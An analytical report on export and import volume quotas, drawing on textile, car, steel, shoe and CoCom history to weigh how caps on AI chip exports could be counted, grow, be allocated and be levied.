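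The surge also led to new quotas with a much higher starting point. As a condition of joining the WTO, China had agreed that members could restrict its textile exports until the end of 2008 if their markets were disrupted. After American producers lobbied for protection, the United States limited 22 product groups. For cotton trousers, one year without a quota raised the limit far more than two decades of growth allowances had. The 2006 limit was 19.7 million dozen, about eight times the 2004 quota, and it rose by 15% in 2007 and 13% in 2008.

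### The Japanese car limit

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States had no scheduled growth. It was a voluntary export restraint, a limit that an exporting country places on its own sales, usually under pressure from the importing country. In May 1981, after talks with American officials, the Japanese government announced that it would cut exports by 7.7%, to 1.68 million cars, in the fiscal year ending in March 1982. It kept the same ceiling for a second year, according to a Congressional Research Service brief first issued in 1980 and later updated. The Los Angeles Times (1985) gave the early ceiling as 1.63 million, but Toyota's company history, *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, gives the higher figure.

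Japan raised the limit to 1.85 million in fiscal 1984 and 2.3 million in fiscal 1985. The increase from 1.68 million averaged about 8% a year over four years, but the yearly increases were zero, zero, 10% and 24%.

The largest increase came after the United States stopped asking for a limit. In *Statement on Japanese Automobile Export Restraints*, President Reagan (1985) announced that he would not urge Japan to extend the restraint. Automotive Fleet (1985) reported that the Japanese government still set its own quota because it feared an American backlash over the trade deficit.

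The same limit was probably more restrictive in some years than in others. The USITC found that sales of American-made cars had fallen by 21% in 1980, from 8.0 million to 6.3 million. A flat ceiling would have cost Japanese carmakers less in a depressed market than it did once sales recovered.

The limit appears to have stopped restricting exports around 1987, when Japan began exporting fewer than 2.3 million cars. By then, Japanese companies were building cars in the United States. WardsAuto's *Maybe Trump, Clinton Should Consider Reagan-Style Import Restraints* lists Honda's plant in Ohio in 1982, Nissan's in Tennessee in 1983, Toyota's in California in 1984 and Mazda's in Michigan in 1987. The dollar also lost nearly half its value after September 1985, which cut the profit on each exported car.

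An unnamed Japanese official told reporters in December 1985 that Japan would drop its restraint on car exports the following year, but Japan kept a ceiling into the 1990s, long after the 2.3 million limit had stopped constraining exports. Although negotiators had raised the ceiling, it lapsed largely because carmakers had begun building cars in the United States for the same customers. The restraint had given them a reason to do so, since a car built in Ohio did not count as an export.

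### Automatic, indexed and negotiated increases

With an automatic increase, exporters and buyers know the limit years ahead and can plan factories and orders around it. The 6% textile rule also required an importing country to show why a lower rate was necessary. Exporters gained most from the automatic increase when the market was weak, because their quotas kept growing while total sales did not. In a fast-growing market, domestic producers gained, because imports could not grow as fast as sales.

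An indexed increase follows the market, as a moving baseline does. In 1977 the European Community wanted to hold imports of its most sensitive textiles at roughly their 1976 share of the market. This would have kept European producers from losing more market share to imports, but exporters would have lost their guaranteed growth, and their quotas could have shrunk in a recession. The exporters with the lowest costs had the most to lose, because their market share would otherwise have risen.

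Negotiated increases favour whichever side does better if the talks fail. When an importing country could not justify an exception to the textile rule, the limit rose by 6%, so an exporter could refuse a lower rate. Japan's car restraint would have expired if Japan had not renewed it, so American carmakers depended on continued political pressure. Negotiation also makes planning harder. In 1983, a Japanese carmaker planning its 1985 production for the American market had no schedule of future limits to consult.

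Governments can also attach conditions to an increase. Under a textile agreement described by the European Commission (2003), Vietnam's quotas would rise to agreed levels each year only if Vietnam met certain commitments. If it did not meet them in 2004 or 2005, the quotas would grow by just 3% a year. Such a condition gives the side setting the quota some leverage after the agreement is signed, if the exporter wants the extra volume and both sides can tell whether it has complied.

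Textile-importing governments wanted quotas to grow slowly, while exporting governments wanted fast growth. With a quota on strategic technology, the exporting government instead wants to limit supply, and its own firms join the foreign buyer in asking for more. Yearly negotiations would let officials respond to new evidence about the danger, but would also give those firms a yearly chance to lobby.

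An automatic schedule offers some protection from lobbying, but it requires officials to forecast demand. If their forecast is too low, the quota can unintentionally become close to a ban. For example, Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If demand grew at that rate and the quota grew by 11% a year, the share of demand covered by the quota would fall to about 9% of its original level after three years.

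## Choosing the unit that is capped

A growth allowance of 10% lets exporters ship 10% more of whatever the quota counts. Exporters can also switch to bigger cars if the quota counts cars, or to more expensive steel if it counts tonnes. Economists call this quality upgrading. It can weaken a quota that protects an industry, but it weakens a quota on AI chips more, because a better chip gives the buyer more of the computing power that the government wants to limit.

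### Why a limit on units favours dearer goods

The right to export one car costs the same whether the exporter uses it for a basic model or a luxury one. In *The Composition of Trade within Import-restricted Product Categories* (1979), the economist Rodney Falvey argued that a quota therefore makes the luxury model cheaper relative to the basic one.

Suppose competition keeps prices equal to costs, at $4,000 for a basic car and $8,000 for a luxury one. A government then limits the total number of cars exported, and the right to export one becomes worth $1,000. Both prices rise by $1,000, because exporters would use their quota for whichever model earned more until the profits evened out. A 25% tariff would add $1,000 to the price of the basic car but $2,000 to the price of the luxury one.

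| | Basic car | Luxury car | Luxury price as a multiple of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $4,000 | $8,000 | 2.0 |
| Quota worth $1,000 a car | $5,000 | $9,000 | 1.8 |
| 25% tariff | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 |

The quota raises the price of the basic car by 25% and the luxury car by only 12.5%, so some buyers switch to the luxury car. The tariff does not cause this switch. Manufacturers can also improve the cars, since adding $500 of equipment uses no extra quota.

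Buyers will not switch if they need different grades of a product in fixed proportions. Falvey's argument also assumes that exporters can cheaply change what they make and want to maximize profit, which is not true of every exporter.

### Evidence from cars, steel and shoes

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States, which began in 1981, capped the number of cars, not their value. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, used data on 22 Japanese models to work out how much of the price increase that followed came from improvements in the cars. Feenstra estimated what buyers paid for features such as weight, horsepower and air conditioning, then used these estimates to predict each car's price, which served as the measure of its quality.

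Between 1980 and 1981 the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8% and their quality by 6.0%. Small American cars, which Feenstra used to allow for general inflation, rose by 11.4% in price and 0.7% in quality. The restraint therefore appears to have raised Japanese prices by 8.4%, and higher quality appears to account for 5.3 percentage points, or about two-thirds, of that increase.

The number of Japanese cars in the sample fell by about 3%, from 1.778 million to 1.721 million. But imports measured as the number of cars multiplied by their average quality were nearly 3% higher than in 1980. The comparison uses calendar years, so it includes three months before the restraint began.

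A few expensive models accounted for much of the change. Toyota made its Cressida heavier and more powerful, and the Datsun 810 Maxima gained air conditioning and an automatic transmission as standard equipment. Apart from a model launched in 1980, these two had the largest percentage increases in sales. Sales of models under $7,000 showed no clear trend.

Japanese companies might have moved towards better cars even without the export limit, but trucks provide a useful comparison. From August 1980 the United States charged a 25% tariff on compact trucks, while it relied on Japan's export limit for cars. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) found substantial upgrading in cars between 1979 and 1985 but no clear change in trucks, which is consistent with Falvey's argument. Over roughly the same period, the average price of an imported Japanese car rose by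 $2,900. *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, from the textbook publisher Macmillan, attributes $1,650 of this to better quality and $1,100 to quota rent, the extra profit from scarcity.

From 1969 Japan and the European Community limited the tonnage of steel they sold to the United States. The evidence from this period is useful because one limit broke down partway through. Steel products ranged in price from $41 to $2,387 a ton, so exporters had plenty of room to shift to more expensive products. In *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74*, Boorstein and Feenstra (1987) compared the average price of a ton with a price index that held the mix of products constant. They treated the gap as the change in quality.

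Quality rose by 6.9% in the first year, about half the increase in the average price. The agreement collapsed in 1971 after President Nixon put a surcharge on imports. Foreign producers exceeded their quotas, imports rose by nearly half, and quality fell by 4.1%. Quality rose by 7.4% over the whole period, and fell by 1.4% from 1975 to 1978, when there were few restrictions.

When governments renewed the steel agreement in 1972, they added specific limits on stainless and tool steel, two of the most expensive kinds. Little upgrading followed, but this was a weak test because the limits soon stopped restricting most trade. Boorstein found that later agreements with very detailed product categories reduced upgrading but did not end it.

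The findings on shoes are mixed. South Korea and Taiwan limited their shoe exports to the United States from 1977 to 1981. *Measuring quality change in quota-constrained import markets* (Aw and Roberts, 1986) used American import data and found upgrading in most quota categories. This upgrading explained 12% of the rise in average prices, a much smaller share than for cars.

de Melo and Winters (1989), in *Price and Quality Effects of VERs*, used Korean export data instead, which let them compare Korea's sales to restricted and unrestricted markets. They found slight downgrading. Their figures imply that the quality of Korean shoes sold to the United States hardly changed during the restraint but rose by about 5% a year in the other years they studied. Quality growth also slowed in other markets during the restraint, so the limit may not have been the cause. They suggested that changing the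 product mix was too costly, or that Korean exporters cared more about earning foreign currency than about profit.

The evidence that quotas push exporters towards higher-quality goods is therefore strong for cars and steel but mixed for shoes. Textiles provide further evidence, since Chinese exporters shifted towards cheaper, lower-quality clothes when the quotas ended in 2005.

In these industries the effect was also small enough that a cap on quantity still limited trade. Chips improve much faster. Epoch AI's estimates for Broadcom imply that computing power per chip shipped rose by about 21% in one quarter of 2026, nearly three times the quality increase in steel over five years. No quota caused that increase, but a limit on the number of chips would give buyers more reason to choose the best ones.

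### The cap of 500,000 chips

In 2025 the United States reportedly agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That June, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) warned in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that this cap might appear fixed but that chips would become far more capable. The chairman asked the government to limit total computing power instead.

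The difference between two generations of Nvidia chips shows why. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, compared with about 15,800 for an H100. The same quota therefore allows:

- filled with H100s: 500,000 × 15,800 = 7.9 billion TPP a year
- filled with B200s: 500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP a year

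The second total is 2.3 times the first. A quota growing by 10% a year would take almost nine years to rise that much, but a buyer could get the same increase by ordering the newer chip.

Even the word "chip" needs a definition. A B200 contains two main pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, while an H100 has one. If officials counted these dies instead of packages, a cap of 500,000 would allow 250,000 B200s. Their combined 9 billion TPP is only 14% more than that of 500,000 H100s. Japan's car restraint had a similar problem with vehicles such as the Toyota Land Cruiser, for which the Japanese government set a separate limit.

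With a limit on total TPP, a buyer who chooses more powerful chips gets fewer of them. Suppose the baseline is 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP, and the growth allowance is 10% a year. By year 5 the limit is 2.54 billion TPP, enough for about 71,000 B200s. The buyer gets 61% more computing power from 29% fewer chips, which an exporter accustomed to counting chips might see as a cut.

### What TPP leaves out

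TPP does not measure a chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can fetch data from memory), which matters more than calculation speed for some uses of AI.

After the US government tightened its limits on TPP and on performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. The H20 uses the same basic silicon as the H100 but has a lower processing speed. According to Tom's Hardware, it performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 1,980 trillion for the H100. That gives it a TPP of about 2,370, just below one of the American limits, which started at 2,400. But the H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100 (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35) and more memory (96 gigabytes compared with 80).

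A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each one. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip is serving one user, an H100 at full bandwidth can read them all about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 therefore generates text 19% faster, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

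The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights then helps answer all of them. With 70 billion weights and two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations. The H20 can process at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 14,100. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 simultaneous users. Real systems have other limits, but the calculation agrees with ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, which put the H20's speed advantage at 20% for small groups of requests. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* gives the same 20% for running models in general, which is too broad. The H20 is much weaker for training, where computing speed matters more.

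A limit on total TPP would make chips like the H20 more attractive. An exporter with enough quota for 100,000 H100s could instead ship about 669,000 H20s. The buyer would get the same TPP but eight times the memory bandwidth. Many buyers would not want to pay for and house nearly seven times as many chips, but a company that mainly runs models for individual users might.

NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the three months to 27 April 2025. On 9 April the US government told the company that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of them. Officials said the chips might end up in a supercomputer, according to a filing by NVIDIA (2025). The government left the TPP limit unchanged and added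 a control on bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

In its January 2026 rule on chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) likewise paired a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave no explicit reason for the bandwidth limit, but the H20 suggests it may have wanted to prevent manufacturers from keeping a processor just below 21,000 TPP and attaching much faster memory. Both limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second), which BIS named as an example of a chip that would qualify.

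BIS defined bandwidth so that a manufacturer cannot pass the test by moving memory to another part of the circuit board. The definition covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and an exporter who leaves a connection to memory out of the interconnect figure must include it in the memory figure.

The unit also affects comparisons between countries. To compare Chinese chip production with American exports, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) used TPP to convert forecasts for Huawei's chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H200. The average of two forecasts, 300,000 and 700,000 chips, was equivalent to about 390,000 H200s. But this method treats an H200 and an H100 as equal, because they have the same processor die and TPP. The H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at running models, as the Institute for Progress notes.

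The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, but only about 20% more memory bandwidth. Someone worried about training would count one H200 as six or seven H20s, while someone worried about running models for individual users might count it as little more than one.

### Comparing the units

Officials could also limit the electricity the chips use or the money buyers spend on them. The table shows how much the computing power allowed under each limit would change if a buyer who had used the full limit on H100s switched to another chip. The power figures use the chips' rated maximums: 700 watts for the H100, 1,000 for the B200 and 400 for the H20.

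| Unit | How officials would count it | TPP after a switch to B200s | Memory bandwidth after a switch to H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipping records | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| TPP | Number of chips × tested performance | Unchanged | 8 times |
| Memory bandwidth | Number of chips × tested bandwidth | 0.95 times | Unchanged |
| Power | Rated power at export, or electricity meters later | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
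| Money | Invoices | Depends on prices | Depends on prices |

Chips are the easiest to count, but a limit on their number allows more computing power with every new generation. Counting TPP or bandwidth takes more work, because officials have to know what each model can do. This is manageable when a few companies sell a few models in large numbers. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory checks the specifications, and it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

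TPP stays useful as a measure for longer than a chip count, though developers can still get more out of each unit of it. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both. If a model works just as well at 8 bits, the same quota allows twice as much useful work. Storing weights in fewer bits also lets a chip do more with the same memory bandwidth, because it has less data to read. Better algorithms let developers do more under a cap set in any of the units in the table.

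A limit on power would suit a stock cap better than a flow cap, because inspectors can check a data centre's electricity supply years after the chips arrive, and a large site's supply is hard to hide. But a meter cannot distinguish the power used by imported chips from that used by domestic chips or cooling equipment. A power limit also favours the most efficient chips, much as a limit on the number of cars favours luxury models. Exporters must already tell BIS a chip's peak power when they apply under the January rule, although the rule does not limit it.

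A limit on value removes the incentive in Falvey's argument, because a car that costs twice as much uses twice as much quota. For this reason, De Melo and Winters expected no shift in the product mix from Japan's limit on the value of leather shoe imports. For chips, however, prices are a poor guide to computing power. If the price of a unit of TPP fell by 30% a year, a fixed value limit would allow 43% more TPP each year. Buyers and sellers could also put a false price on the invoice or move part of the payment into a separate service contract.

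Officials could instead set two totals and require shipments to stay within both. Suppose they set them at the combined TPP and combined memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. The bandwidth limit would hold a buyer to about 84,000 H20s, instead of the 669,000 that TPP alone would permit. It would also allow about 42,000 B200s, which together have slightly less TPP than 100,000 H100s.

The volume condition in the January 2026 rule counts only TPP. It applies to each product separately, so counting TPP gives the same result as counting chips unless the product's specifications change. A buyer could still accumulate more bandwidth by using several eligible products, because BIS set no limit on the total.

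## Dividing the quota and the profit that scarcity creates

Once officials set a national limit, they must decide which companies may export under it. Each share of the quota is worth money because a quota that restricts sales also raises the price, creating extra profit called quota rent.

### Where the rent comes from

Suppose a machine costs $10,000 to make and competition keeps its export price at that level. Foreign customers buy 150,000 machines a year at that price, and 10,000 fewer for every $1,000 increase. If the exporting government caps sales at 100,000 a year, the price rises to $15,000, where customers want only 100,000. The machines still cost $10,000 to make, so the rent is $5,000 × 100,000, or $500 million a year.

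Buyers pay all of the profit that scarcity creates. They lose another $125 million (½ × 50,000 × $5,000), which nobody receives, because they go without 50,000 machines that were each worth between $10,000 and $15,000 to them. In this example they spend $1.5 billion a year, the same as before, and get a third fewer machines.

| Arrangement | Who receives the $500 million |
|---|---|
| Import quota, with free licences for importers | Importing firms, which buy at $10,000 and resell at $15,000 |
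| Export quota, with free licences for exporters | Exporting firms |
| Auction of export licences | The exporting government, because firms will bid up to $5,000 a licence |
| Auction of import licences | The importing government |

Japan's limit on car exports was an export quota, so Japanese carmakers and their dealers kept the rent. The Macmillan textbook's estimate of $1,100 a car implies a rent of about $2.0 billion a year at the fiscal 1984 limit of 1.85 million cars, and $2.5 billion at the 1985 limit. These totals depend on how much of the price increase came from better cars. If the estimate of that amount is wrong by $100 a car, the annual rent changes by around $200 million.

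A growth allowance can reduce the rent. If the quota in the example rises to 110,000 machines, the price falls to $14,000 and the rent to $440 million. Each exporter would like a bigger share, but the firms that already hold quota are better off as a group if the total does not grow.

The example assumes that many exporters compete. A single seller would limit sales even without a quota. It would earn the most by selling 75,000 machines at $17,500, so a cap of 100,000 would have no effect. A high price is therefore poor evidence of quota rent when one company dominates a market, as Nvidia does in AI chips. Nvidia (2026) reported that 75% of its revenue in the quarter ending in July was gross profit, and nearly all of that revenue came from sales outside any quota.

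### Five ways to divide a quota

Governments often divide a quota among firms according to their past shipments. This is simple and gives established firms some certainty, but it shuts out newcomers and can reward firms for selling at a loss, as it did among Chinese refrigerant makers. Their incentive to do so ended when the baseline period closed. If officials recalculate shares every year, firms always have a reason to ship at a loss to protect next year's share.

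If licences go to whoever applies first, firms rush to ship at the start of the year. A firm will spend up to $5,000 a machine on faster freight, storage or early production to get ahead of its rivals, and this spending can use up much of the rent. Officials can reduce the rush by releasing the quota in quarterly portions.

Officials can also choose the recipients. This lets them exclude an exporter with a poor compliance record, but it gives firms a reason to spend money on lobbying. China officially allocated its textile quotas by past performance, as most countries did, but *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) describes political favouritism as rampant in the 1980s. Firms run by people affiliated with the army received quota in return for supporting the government, and got more after the army backed the government during the 1989 Tiananmen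 crisis.

An auction gives licences to the firms that can earn the most from them, and the government collects the profit that scarcity creates. It also shows officials how far demand exceeds the limit. The main risk is that one rich company buys most of the licences to keep its rivals out. From 2000, China let selected firms bid for up to 30% of the quota for some textile products.

With tradable permits, officials can hand out quota by any method, and firms can resell it. Hong Kong let its firms transfer textile quota, so quota had a market price, which economists have used to estimate how tightly the limits restricted other exporters. A firm that received quota free could keep collecting the scarcity rent after it stopped making clothes. China banned such trading, but a black market developed in the 1980s, and some quota went unused because its holders could not legally sell it.

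Exporters of strategic goods could trade permits among themselves without much risk, as long as officials still approved every end user. But if foreign buyers could trade permits, an approved company could sell its permit to one that officials had refused.

### China's textile quotas and the wrong firms

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether China's quotas had gone to its most productive exporters by comparing exports of the same products to different markets. In 2004, for instance, Chinese exporters needed quota to sell men's cotton pyjamas in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. If pyjama exports to the first two changed much more than exports to the European Union when the quotas ended in 2005, the quotas were the likely reason.

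Their benchmark was an auction, in which firms pay the same licence fee for every garment. Such a fee adds a larger percentage to the price of cheap garments, as it does to the price of basic cars in Falvey's argument. If firms had been paying this fee, removing it would have helped the most productive existing exporters most, because they had the lowest prices.

After the quotas ended, firms already exporting a product to a market lost 12 percentage points of market share there, compared with the trend in quota-free markets. State-owned firms lost 15 points in all, while private Chinese firms gained 9 and foreign-owned firms gained 5.5. Prices fell by 17 percentage points relative to quota-free goods, and about two-thirds of that drop came from new exporters with lower prices replacing old ones. Most of the gains went to firms that were already exporting other products, so the quotas had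 kept out experienced companies as well as beginners.

The existing exporters may have lacked the capacity to grow. But everyone had known the end date for ten years, and expanding an existing product line is probably easier than starting a new one.

Khandelwal and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that 71% of the productivity gain from ending the quotas came from ending their poor allocation, and 29% from removing the limit on exports. They also estimated that China could have raised the industry's productivity by 15 percentage points if it had kept the quotas and auctioned them.

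These last figures are less certain than the changes in market share. The customs data did not include productivity, so the economists inferred it from prices and ownership. They also did not know the government's allocation rule, so they built a rough one to match the results. Officials may also have had goals other than efficiency, such as jobs in poorer provinces.

The finding probably matters less for AI chips than for clothing. Thousands of Chinese firms exported clothes, while a few American companies sell nearly all the advanced chips that a quota would cover. Officials would therefore have less reason to worry about which exporter gets a licence and more reason to worry about which foreign customer gets the chips.

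### A government share of chip sales

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales to China. According to NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025), Trump asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained it down. Trump presented the payment as the price of loosening the controls: "I want you to pay us as a country something." News outlets reported that AMD had agreed to pay the same share for one of its chips.

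According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter, and the government's share would have been $1.1 billion.

For the more powerful H200, the government raised the share to 25% and moved to collect it through an import tariff instead. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia could have shipped them straight to China, but the January 2026 export rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them first. They therefore incur the tariff on imported chips meant for customers abroad. CNAS concluded that the two policies together work as a 25% export fee. It found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified under the rule and also fell under the tariff.

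Liberal.gr (2026), a Greek news site relaying Reuters, reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At that price the levy is about $6,750 a chip. When so many orders go unfilled, the buyers who get chips also get some of the rent, because they pay less than others would have offered. The US government influenced who those buyers were by licensing sales to named Chinese companies, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

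In theory, a levy on a good under a binding quota falls on the exporter. If the government in the earlier example charged exporters $2,500 a machine, they would still sell the full quota, so buyers would still pay $15,000 and the exporters' rent would fall by half. Exporters would sell less than the quota only if the levy exceeded $5,000.

The resemblance to Nvidia's case is probably superficial. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. But it also reported that the Chinese government had restricted purchases and that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. The American limit therefore did not hold sales down, and the tariff probably came out of Nvidia's ordinary profit margin rather than any quota rent.

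Taking a percentage of sales can also give the government a financial incentive to loosen a limit that exists for security reasons, where an auction would not. When the quota in the example rises from 100,000 to 110,000 machines, a 25% share of sales rises from $375 million to $385 million, while auction revenue falls from $500 million to $440 million.

### The legal objections

Besides the constitutional ban on export taxes, the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. Several former officials cited the fee ban to Export Compliance Daily (2025) when they questioned the 15% deal. A BIS official told the publication that the licences did not mention the payment. That might help the government argue that it charged no fee for them, but Trump had publicly described the payment as a condition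 of letting Nvidia sell.

Governments can charge exporters for a service, but the charge must be related to what the service costs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* noted that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down an export charge that Congress had approved as a "user fee". A law professor quoted by Fortune (2025) said the 15% charge was clearly not a user fee and could think of nothing to call it except a tax. According to Tom's Hardware, the State Department charges arms manufacturers an annual fee, but Congress authorised it and the amount does not depend on sales.

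The White House at first offered no legal defence. Its spokesperson said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. It later defended the H200 charge as a tariff on imports, which Trump imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House argued that the tariff would encourage domestic chip production and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*.

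Dong (2026) rejects that argument in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group who was urging companies and states to sue, points out that the tariff exempts nearly all chips that Americans import for their own use. The remaining chips enter the country only because the government requires it, so the tariff can hardly reduce American dependence on imports. Dong also argues that only Congress can create a tax, whatever the president calls it.

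Sending H200s through the United States gives the government an import to tax, but the chips then leave from American soil, which makes them look much more like exports under the Constitution. H20s went from Taiwan to China, so the government could argue that they were never "exported from any State", the phrase used in the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban covers such goods.

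Nvidia's top lawyer apparently had doubts too. In December 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the lawyer's testimony to the committee. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks as saying that the lawyer had warned there was no legal way simply to hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround. Meeks also said that the president had first sought 50%, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*. Meeks opposes the policy, and the committee heard the testimony in private.

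The same laws would make it hard for the US government to auction an export quota. A winning bid is a payment for permission to export, so a court might well treat it as a licence fee or an export tax. Congress could repeal the ban on fees, but not the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Free licences would avoid the problem and leave the rent with the exporters.

### Where the levies stand

The government did not make the 15% levy a formal rule in the weeks after Trump announced it. At the end of August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations*). Nvidia went on to sell only about $60 million of H20s under the licences, so a 15% levy would have come to about $9 million.

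The 25% tariff has applied to actual shipments, though fewer than the early orders suggested. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff came to about $600 million. In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments. Around the same time, some 600,000 H200s were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*).

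No court appears to have ruled on either levy. Courts have rejected two of Trump's broader tariff programmes, and 25 states sued over a third in August 2026, as Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026) reported. But those tariffs were imposed under other statutes, so the rulings do not settle whether Section 232 covers the chip tariff. The companies that pay the levy have little reason to sue, because they would be challenging the deal that lets them sell to China. Dong argues that their competitors, other chip buyers and some states could sue instead.

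## Earlier volume limits on strategic technology

In the 1950s Western governments allowed certain goods to be exported to the Soviet bloc only in fixed amounts. From 1989 the United States also limited how many satellites Chinese rockets, and later Russian and Ukrainian ones, could launch for foreign customers. The 1950s limits were meant to protect security, while the launch limits mainly protected American rocket makers.

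### CoCom's quantitative list

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in early 1950. Its members came to include the United States, Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. CoCom had no founding treaty, its decisions had to be unanimous, and it could not enforce them, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research agency of the US Congress.

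CoCom divided industrial goods into three lists. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without special permission. They could sell List II goods up to a set value or number of units. They could sell List III goods freely but had to monitor how buyers used them.

The US government graded goods because they differ in how much they add to a rival's military power. According to the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, a report to Congress in May 1954, an item could also become more or less strategic as supplies behind the Iron Curtain changed.

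Debates over China in 1957 show how members agreed on quotas. Britain had just abandoned the stricter controls that CoCom members had applied to China since the Korean War, and 25 items now needed quotas for exports to China. According to Hansard (1957), the record of British parliamentary debates, trade minister Sir David Eccles told Parliament that the committee in Paris would recommend the amounts. He said some quotas would probably be global and the rest divided among exporting countries, with some room for adjustment.

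The Chinese quotas came on top of those for Eastern Europe, and the governments kept the amounts confidential. In Hansard's *Trade with China*, one member of Parliament complained that exporters were losing large orders for machine tools, turbo-generators and roller bearings while they waited, because they could not tell Chinese buyers how much they could ship. Another asked why the United States, which did no trade with China, should help decide how much Britain could sell.

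By 2 August Eccles had recommendations for nearly all the items. But CoCom's chairman did not rule on two of them until 10 September, although the quota period had started in August, according to the American aid agency ICA's memo *IL II Quotas for Communist China, August* (1957). The members appear to have negotiated amounts for short periods instead of calculating them from a baseline and a growth allowance. That let them respond to events but left exporters little basis for planning.

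The amounts were secret, so it is hard to calculate fill rates or tell how many of the quotas restricted trade. Exporters could lose sales because of the delay even where a quota turned out to be generous.

### Policing the limits, and the cuts of 1954

The exporting country was mainly responsible for checking shipments. From 1951, CoCom members supported each other with a system of paired certificates. An importer promised its own government not to re-export the goods without approval, and that government later confirmed their arrival. The system covered quantity-controlled goods as well as embargoed ones, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a study by American officials.

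In January 1955 members added a second check, on goods passing through their ports to the Soviet bloc. They let an embargoed item through only with a certificate from the exporting country. This check did not cover the quota goods on List II. Inspectors could presume that an embargoed machine without a certificate was illegal, but to judge a machine under quota they would have needed to know how many had already been shipped.

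Even embargoes did not stop all shipments. The group's companion study, *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), reported that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper had reached the bloc in one year in the early 1950s. Under American law, countries that shipped embargoed goods could lose aid. By July 1955 the president had made exceptions on eight occasions, for shipments worth $17.6 million, and had not ended aid to any country.

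In August 1954 the members cut List II from 90 items to 20 and the embargo list from about 250 to 170, according to the British government's announcement (Hansard, 1954). They also shortened the watch list. The American drafting group's reasons included the prospect of a long period of tension short of war, Western Europe's growing need for markets, and the hope that members could enforce a shorter list more effectively.

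Earlier that year, American intelligence agencies had assessed a much larger relaxation in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade* (1954). They considered ending all quantity limits and most of the embargo, while keeping the ban on arms and the most sensitive technology. They expected bloc imports to rise by $500 million to $1 billion a year, but the net gain to be only $300 million to $600 million a year, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the European bloc's output.

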